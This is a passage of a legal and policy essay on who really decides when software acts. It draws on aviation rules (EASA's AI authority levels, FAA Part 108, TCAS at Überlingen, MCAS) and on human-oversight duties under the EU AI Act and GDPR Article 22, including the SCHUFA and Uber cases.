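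The pilot in command has the final say, but other people make many of the choices on a normal flight. Dispatchers plan the route, and controllers assign altitudes that American pilots must generally keep to unless they face an emergency or a collision alert. An investigator who identifies the pilot in command knows who could have overruled the others, but may still not know who chose to descend.

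### When an aircraft counts as autonomous

According to AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)*, the Chicago Convention's article on pilotless aircraft applies to all uncrewed aircraft, whether remotely piloted, fully autonomous or a combination of the two. ICAO's guidance on drones uses "autonomous" for an aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. EU drone rules similarly treat an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. The Swiss regulator FOCA (2025) includes the condition "No autonomous operations" in an application form for one class of drone flights and ties it to the remote pilot's ability to keep control.

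This test gives different results from those for weapons and cars. Suppose an armed drone searches for and attacks tanks, while an operator can call it back at any time. The Pentagon would classify it as autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it is not autonomous under the aviation test because the operator can intervene. A drone delivering parcels along a programmed route is not autonomous under the EU rules either, even if its remote pilot is reading a newspaper, as long as the pilot has working controls. But a car that drove itself while its user read a newspaper would be travelling "autonomously" under the British Act, because nobody would be controlling it or watching the road.

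The aviation test is easier to apply to a design than the other two, because an inspector can check whether the controls work. But it requires little of the pilot, who may not know what the drone is doing.

A lost radio link is a harder case, because the pilot can no longer intervene. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes it from the definition, along with emergency procedures that leave the pilot unable to change the drone's course. Otherwise, a radio failure could turn a lawful flight into a prohibited one. Under this exclusion, if two drones flew home in the same way and nobody could stop either, only the one whose operator had planned it that way would be autonomous.

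### EASA's levels of authority

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA set out a more detailed scheme for systems that use machine learning. The scheme is based on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished and on how much authority the person keeps. The person or the system has authority over a decision if the other does not have to approve it.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | When the person can override it |
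|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | The person makes every decision |
| 1B, assistance | Helps choose between options | Full | The person makes every decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full | At any time, after checking any decision |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions fairly independently and acts on them | Partial | At any time |
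| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts while a person oversees it, possibly from a distance | Limited | For selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Never |

A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at level 1B. An automatic landing system is at level 2A if it can decide to continue the approach but the pilot can still abort the landing. EASA's example of level 2B is a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the pilot and renegotiates who does what during the flight. At level 3A, one operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight after an alert.

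EASA's "authority" is different from the "final authority" of the pilot in command. A virtual co-pilot that changes course without asking has authority in EASA's sense, but the human can reverse the change and so keeps final authority. At level 2B, the human therefore has only partial authority in EASA's sense but, according to EASA, remains accountable for the operation. This is reasonable if the pilot notices the change in time. Otherwise, the pilot is accountable for a decision that EASA's scheme attributes to the machine.

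At level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. EASA acknowledged in 2024 that this would require "specific considerations" about accountability and left them for later guidance.

An AI system's level is also fixed, unlike SAE's levels for cars, which apply to the feature in use. It reflects the most that the system can do, so a virtual co-pilot is at level 2B even on a flight when it only reads out the weather. Manufacturers in doubt must assume the higher level. The 2024 scheme does not cover conventional autopilots, whose rules engineers write by hand. EASA said that it would initially keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions.

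The rules that would give this approach legal force are still incomplete. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and covers levels 1 and 2. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should also allow AI in other areas of aviation later. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for particular kinds of aviation. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

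EASA also published a draft third issue of the concept paper on June 3, 2026, and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to level 3, where the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation", according to the consultation announcement (EASA, 2026). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes two kinds of oversight that the draft proposes for such systems. With "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With "delegated oversight", a separate technical system imitates a watchful human. The second method might prevent accidents, but it leaves nobody in the position of a pilot in command. In its September paper, EASA suggested that regulators ask applicants who "remains responsible for the decision or action" at this level, so that question was apparently still open.

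Pilots' organisations want to keep the older arrangement. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' union wants humans to be the only decision-makers, which would seem to rule out level 2B as well as level 3. In a joint paper with the union, the international pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) argued that AI must support pilots and that humans should keep full control and accountability. Pilots have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but their caution has some independent support. EASA studied flights on which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. IFALPA told ICAO that EASA concluded in May 2025 that a level of safety equal to normal crewing "can currently not be demonstrated".

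### Part 108: authority over a fleet

The United States is considering a bigger change for drones. Under the FAA's Part 107 rules, a remote pilot in command is responsible for each flight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout, unless the FAA grants a waiver. This requirement makes long delivery routes and pipeline inspections impractical. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight and divide the pilot's job among company roles.

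The operator, usually a company, would be responsible for its drones and for complying with the rules. It would have to appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA calls "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft" (quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*). A flight coordinator would provide tactical oversight. The supervisor would qualify through training or experience and, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, would not need a specific FAA certificate. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* calls this a radical shift away from licensing individual pilots.

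The FAA kept the words "final authority" but gave one supervisor that authority over a whole fleet. Suppose a company has 200 drones in the air, and the software on one of them reroutes it around a storm and into a power line. The supervisor, who may have been at home, had final authority over the flight without knowing it was happening. The flight coordinator might have intervened, but only if an alert had singled out that drone. The supervisor may still have made important decisions, such as how many drones one coordinator may handle and in what weather they may fly. Those are a manager's decisions, and it would be more accurate to hold the supervisor responsible for them than to treat the supervisor as the pilot of 200 aircraft.

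Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A pilot in command could therefore have a duty to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

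Part 108 is not yet final, and its roles may differ from those in the proposal. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on July 10, 2026, but its substance was not public, as Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it.

### Collision alerts and Überlingen

Pilots have final authority when a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction, but they must normally follow it. Airliners carry such a system, usually TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision could be about half a minute away, it issues a "resolution advisory" such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

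A pilot normally selects an altitude and the autopilot flies to it, but here the collision-avoidance system selects the manoeuvre and, on most aircraft, the pilot carries it out. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots are to follow the advisory immediately, even if a controller has instructed them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Yet The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities* reproduces a rule under which the pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision, including by manoeuvres "based on resolution advisories".

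On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations, while maintenance had degraded the centre's conflict alert and telephone lines. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after that instruction, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

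One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated the instruction to descend. The Tupolev kept descending, the Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. In their 2004 report, German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

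The Tupolev's crew did make a decision, since they chose between two conflicting instructions. But they seem to have misunderstood the choice. The controller's instruction concerned only their aircraft, whereas the advisory was one of a coordinated pair, and the Boeing was already following the other. Even a pilot with a plausible reason to disobey an advisory may cause a collision by doing so, which justifies a rule that leaves little room for judgment. A log showing that pilots complied with 400 advisories out of 400 is close to what regulators want, although a similar record at the guard post would be worrying.

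When a pilot follows an advisory today, it is therefore somewhat artificial to say that the pilot decided to climb. Engineers and regulators largely made that decision when they wrote the software and told pilots to obey it. The pilot decides only whether this is one of the rare cases in which climbing would be dangerous. A machine-learning system that gave the same advice would probably be at EASA's level 1B, where the person has full authority, because the levels do not reflect how free the person is to refuse.

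### Software that takes the controls

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. Engineers designed it to wait until almost the last moment so it would not interfere with deliberate low flying. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

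In cockpit footage that became public in 2016, a student pilot over Arizona loses consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 dives towards the ground. The instructor, in another jet, shouts at the student to recover, and the software pulls the aircraft out of the dive. The student formally had the power to override the system but was unconscious and could not use it. But pilots know what the system does and would almost certainly want it to act then, so it is fair to say that they agree to the manoeuvre in advance. This case is much easier than that of a commander who sends a munition into a valley to look for tanks, because the system has only one manoeuvre and uses it to save the person who accepted it.

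The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls without pilot input. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

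On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches and then handed control to the first officer. The plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had final authority throughout and could have cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but neither pilot knew that MCAS existed.

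Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know, because an existing emergency procedure covered any unwanted movement of the tail. This argument has some support, since a different crew had the same malfunction on the same plane the day before, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. But the procedure works only if the crew recognise the problem among everything else going wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the other alerts and warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

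Ignorance of MCAS explains less of the second crash, because Boeing had told airlines about the system before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that adjusts it manually. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots had been told about MCAS and had the authority to stop it, but they did not have enough time or physical strength to do so.

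### Authority without knowledge or time

The best argument for the pilot-in-command rule is that someone must have final authority when a controller, a co-pilot and a machine call for different actions, and a crew in trouble should not have to work out who that is. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, by the European pilots' union ECA, calls the pilot the "safety conscience of the system". If authority moved elsewhere whenever the software did something unexpected, the pilot would lose it when the crew most needed to act.

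A pilot can have final authority over an aircraft without having decided everything it did. Letting something happen is a decision if one knows about it and could prevent it, so a captain who sees the autopilot heading into a storm and leaves it on has decided to fly into the storm. By that test, the Lion Air captain did not decide to let MCAS push the nose down. People at Boeing and the FAA had made the most important choices years earlier, when they had MCAS rely on one sensor and left it out of the manual. The captain's formal authority does not excuse those choices, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

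IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy* proposes to bring formal authority closer to real control by requiring that pilots be continuously aware of any automated system that affects the flight path and able to override or disengage it instantly. The original MCAS would clearly have failed the awareness condition. The F-16's system is harder to judge, because it is most useful when the pilot is unconscious and cannot monitor or override it. An instant override is valuable when the pilot may have information that the software lacks, as is often the case in an airliner but was not for the student over Arizona.

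## Autonomy and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a general law on AI that covers many kinds of software, including systems that rank job applicants, grade exams or assess benefit claims. It requires that people be able to oversee the riskier systems. It divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it, and has no equivalent of the pilot in command. The word "autonomy" appears mainly in the definition of an AI system, where it helps determine which software the Act covers.

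### A low threshold

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. According to *Recital 12* in the Act's preamble, "varying levels of autonomy" means that systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

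A system needs very little independence to pass the autonomy test in the Act's definition of an AI system. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system fails this test only if its design requires "full manual human involvement and intervention". A system whose user has to type in every input still passes if it produces the output by itself. By that reasoning, a pocket calculator would pass the autonomy test too. The test is close to the FAA's definition of automation and much looser than the British test of whether a car travels "autonomously".

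The word "infers" in the Act's definition of an AI system excludes calculators. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission gives several examples of software outside the definition, including ordinary spreadsheets, a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature, and a chess program that assesses positions by fixed rules. But its guidelines do cover older "expert systems", which reason from knowledge that specialists have written down, so software can meet the definition even if people wrote it by hand and it does not learn.

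The Act's definition of an AI system can produce odd results. Suppose an employer's spreadsheet gives applicants two points for each year of experience and five for a degree, and automatically emails a rejection to anyone with fewer than 20. The spreadsheet is probably not an AI system, because people wrote all of its rules, even though nobody is involved once it is set up. A program that learned from past hiring and only suggests candidates to a recruiter is an AI system, although it leaves more to a person. Data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions, may still apply to the spreadsheet.

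The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" arguably excludes almost nothing. It is hard to think of useful software that produces an output but has no independence in the Commission's sense. Without the phrase, the inference test would still limit the Act to much the same systems.

Defenders of the definition usually say it is meant to be broad. Under Recital 12, it should be flexible enough to accommodate rapid technical change, and the Commission points out that "the vast majority of systems" that meet it are not subject to any duties under the Act. A spam filter can be an AI system without its maker having any duties, because other provisions identify the uses that need close regulation.

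A better reason for a broad definition, which the guidelines do not give, is that a demanding test of autonomy would be easy to evade. If the Act covered only systems that act without a person, a supplier could avoid it by adding an "approve" button to its hiring software. This risk justifies a broad definition, but it does not show that the word "autonomy" contributes much to that definition.

### High-risk systems and the person who approves

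Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam grading or decisions on public benefits.

Whether an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change that purpose and therefore "has no effect on the classification". A hiring tool is high-risk whether it rejects applicants itself or only advises a recruiter. The Pentagon takes the opposite approach to weapons, where adding an approve button can make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

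The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system with a listed purpose from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also perform a limited kind of task, such as a narrow procedural one or preparation for someone else's assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's performance at work.

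In its draft, the Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software may sort visa documents into folders for identity papers and travel plans, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement. A program that shows an official the relevant legal provisions is doing only preparatory work. If it recommends an outcome for the particular case, it "plays a decisive role in the assessment or the decision", even though the official makes the final decision. A program that drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications is not.

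The draft guidelines take a more realistic view of influence than a rule based only on who takes the final action. They would treat a label such as the guard post's "hostile" as part of the decision. They also assess linked systems, including agents, as a whole, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts. The draft is not binding. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives May 19 to June 23 as the public comment period.

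### Machine decisions, human duties

Article 3(1) lists "decisions" among a system's outputs, so a machine can produce a decision in the Act's sense. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, software makes a recommendation when it suggests a candidate for people to evaluate, and the recommendation becomes a decision if the software applies it automatically. The guidelines are slightly inconsistent, because they also describe predictions as the outputs that need the least human involvement, even though a decision, as they describe it, needs none.

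The Act places its duties on people and organisations, not on the machine, even when the machine's output is called a decision. Most of these duties fall on providers and deployers. In the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A **deployer** uses a system "under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses it is the deployer.

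The deployer's authority, unlike a pilot's, concerns the use of the system in general, so a bank can be the deployer of a tool even if none of its staff has final authority over a particular result.

A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the bank has no hiring tool, and a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 400 CVs. If the chatbot's supplier markets it as suitable for almost anything, the Commission's draft would treat hiring as one of its intended purposes, and the supplier would have the duties of a high-risk provider. Forbidding such use in the terms of service would not exempt the supplier if its advertising encouraged that use. But if the supplier had clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the bank may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then have to meet design requirements for software it did not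 write. Under the 2026 amendments, a supplier that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to help the new provider meet those requirements.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so autonomy here is a matter of degree, but the Act provides no scale for measuring it. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

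The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column only illustrate how a provider might comply.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Possible feature of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of the kinds of CV it tends to misread, and an alert when its scores shift suddenly |
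| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Occasional test cases with a deliberately wrong ranking |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 means a close match to the job description, not an 80 percent chance of success |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move applicants up the list or view them unranked |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that also holds back unsent rejection emails |

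These clauses require much more than a human in the loop. The soldier who saw only a red box would fail at least the requirements on understanding and interpretation. The clauses also require both knowledge and power, whereas the Lion Air pilots had only the power.

Even so, the provider only has to make oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter who can override the ranking does not breach Article 14 by never doing so. The main American rule on weapons has the same limitation. The clause on automation bias requires especially little, because a person can be aware of a tendency to trust the machine and still trust it too much.

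Article 14 makes human approval a condition of acting in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" suggests that the second person cannot just countersign the first person's conclusion. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where such systems are particularly likely to be used, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

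The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap. It prohibits police from relying solely on a match from recorded material to take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person. It requires something more than the system's output, but does not require a second officer.

### A tool that ranks applicants

Suppose the bank does buy a proper hiring tool, and 400 people apply for one job. The tool scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top ten applications, invites five people to interview and hires one.

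The Commission's draft contains almost the same example. In it, recruiters can review and override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking is "a primary input for decision-making". The exemption would not apply anyway, because predicting how well people suit a job is profiling.

The provider must build in the features that Article 14 calls for, or tell the bank what to do instead. It might instruct the bank to have someone read 20 randomly chosen applications from the bottom half of every list. The bank would then have to do so, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. The provider's duty to make oversight possible can therefore create a duty for the bank to carry it out. But providers have a commercial reason not to ask for too much, because their customers buy such tools to save time.

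The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart might show that the recruiter is in charge of the tool, but not whether the recruiter understands the scores or could reject the whole list without annoying a manager. The Act leaves the bank free to organise its own staff, and does not limit how many applications one recruiter may handle in an hour.

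The bank must also monitor the tool and suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

The decision point for the top ten applicants is the recruiter's choice of whom to interview, but for the applicant in 212th place, whose CV nobody at the bank has opened, it is the ranking. Nothing further will happen to that application unless the recruiter scrolls down. Under the 2025 guidelines, the ranking still seems to be a recommendation, because the bank set up the process for a person to evaluate it. If the tool had automatically emailed a rejection to everyone below tenth place, it would have produced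 a decision, even though the applicant would have been no worse off.

The Act does not settle who rejected this applicant. Article 14 refers in one clause to decisions "taken by natural persons", which would point to the recruiter, and in another to a decision "taken by the deployer", which would point to the bank. Article 26 appears to refer to AI systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", which would point to the tool. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that another article gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems, so the applicant may be able to learn more from the bank.

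Regulators can enforce the Act without settling who made the decision. They could penalise the provider if the recruiter had no way to see low-ranked applications, or the bank if it had put an untrained person in charge. According to Eduverse's summary, fines for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the provider and the bank, not on the recruiter, which gives the recruiter some protection against becoming a "moral crumple zone".

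Even if both companies comply with every duty, the tool might still misread an excellent CV. The applicant would then lose the chance of a job without any person considering the application, and nobody would necessarily have broken the Act. If the ranking was discriminatory, the applicant could still have a claim under EU equality law, which already applies to access to employment.

### Military systems and the delay to 2027

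The Act does not apply to the guard post. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of entity is involved. The exclusion therefore also covers a gun that a private contractor operates for an army. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives as one reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military and defence uses. But there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so European armies have no binding international equivalent of Article 14.

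The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the company behind the guard post also sold its drone-recognition software to an airport, that civilian use would not be exempt, although the software might not be high-risk. The exclusion is harder to apply to security agencies. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, negotiators established the exclusion in the final stages of their talks, and national security is difficult to distinguish from public security in practice. An intelligence service might use a face-matching system to look for foreign agents, and police might use the same system to look for a thief.

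The oversight duties are not yet in force, even for civilian systems. The definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025, and the high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair reason for some delay, since a provider can hardly be confident of meeting a requirement for effective oversight while the standards for it are unfinished.

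The same amendment weakened a general duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The Act still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but until December 2027 the bank's only duty under the Act to teach its recruiters about the tool is the weaker one.

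Many hiring tools may avoid the stricter rules for longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. Under the European Union's amendment, one unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, both the providers and the authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, even if the design never changes.

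## Solely automated decision: when a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that a machine makes about people by itself. It has applied since 2018, so an applicant rejected by a hiring tool does not have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that someone be able to oversee a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether someone really took part in the decision. This makes Article 22 the most direct legal test of whether a human decided, but it is hard for an outsider to apply.

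### The three conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice divided this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have one of those effects. The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, despite the word "right", so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

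The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples of what Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the result. Someone who intervenes at that stage can reverse the decision, but it still counts as solely automated. For example, if software blocks a driver's account on Monday and an employee restores it on Friday, the driver has already lost most of a week's income.

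### What a reviewer has to do

According to the EU data protection regulators' guidelines, as quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The person's part must not be merely symbolic, or a company could avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to press a button. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data.

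The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2025 and published that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, beyond the algorithm's own inputs. This is sensible, because a loan officer who only rereads the data the software used will probably miss what the software missed. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, adds that under the draft, assessors should have real authority to overrule the software and should use it when a case warrants it. A recruiter who never overrides a ranking would fail this test if some of the rankings were clearly wrong.

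### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a private German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

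OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice found that all three conditions were met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The scoring was solely automated, since everyone accepted that it was profiling. Relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", the Court concluded that the score significantly affected the applicant. Producing a score is therefore a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

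In the second step, the Court considered only the work done at SCHUFA, where nobody had considered OQ's case. Although profiling can be one part of a process in which a person decides, the loan officer at the bank matters only to the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected the applicant. A bank could therefore employ an officer who has full authority to lend and signs every refusal, and the score could still be a solely automated decision. Because a low score nearly always settled the outcome unless an officer intervened, the decision was made when the score was calculated rather than when the officer signed.

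The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank might owe it but generally could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

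The ruling works well as a way of getting OQ an explanation, but it is less convincing as an account of who decided. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score becomes a decision because of a factual finding about the lender's behaviour. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks, one of which refuses everyone below 60 while the other studies each applicant's payslips. The score is a decision for the first bank and probably not for the second, although SCHUFA did nothing differently. The first bank's managers also chose the cut-off, so they arguably decided more than SCHUFA did. The Court did not rule out that the bank's refusal could be a second automated decision.

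The same reasoning probably helps the applicant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th out of 400. The ranking seems to be only a recommendation under the AI Act, but it made it almost certain that nobody would open the application, so it plausibly meets all three conditions of Article 22. However, one of the Court's reasons was the risk of a gap in legal protection between two companies, and that does not apply here because the bank runs the tool itself.

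The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the national tax authority in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) to plan how it would check its automated selection tools against Article 22. If software picks the tax returns that inspectors examine, the inspectors decide how much tax people owe, but the software may have decided who faces an inspection. It is debatable whether an inspection affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

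### Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with nominal human review eight months earlier, on April 4, 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers it suspected of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached those decisions. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, but the company said that people made the final decision. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before an account was deactivated.

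The appeal court was not persuaded that the employees' part was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It had been given no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won on this point and that Uber had infringed their right to information. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. One line in WageIndicator's summary gives the opposite outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in the rest of the summary.

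The ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, came on the same day but had less to do with reviewers. According to WageIndicator, the information the drivers wanted included their "fraud probability score", their earning profile and how Ola allocated rides. The court treated the allocation of rides and the fraud score as automated decisions, even though a fraud score does not block anyone's account by itself. The court in SCHUFA later took a similar approach to scores.

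A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The regulator found that software had deactivated drivers temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". If that is right, this case is legally simpler than the 2023 one, because no reviewer's work needs assessing. But in a news report carried by Euronext, Uber said that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber has appealed.

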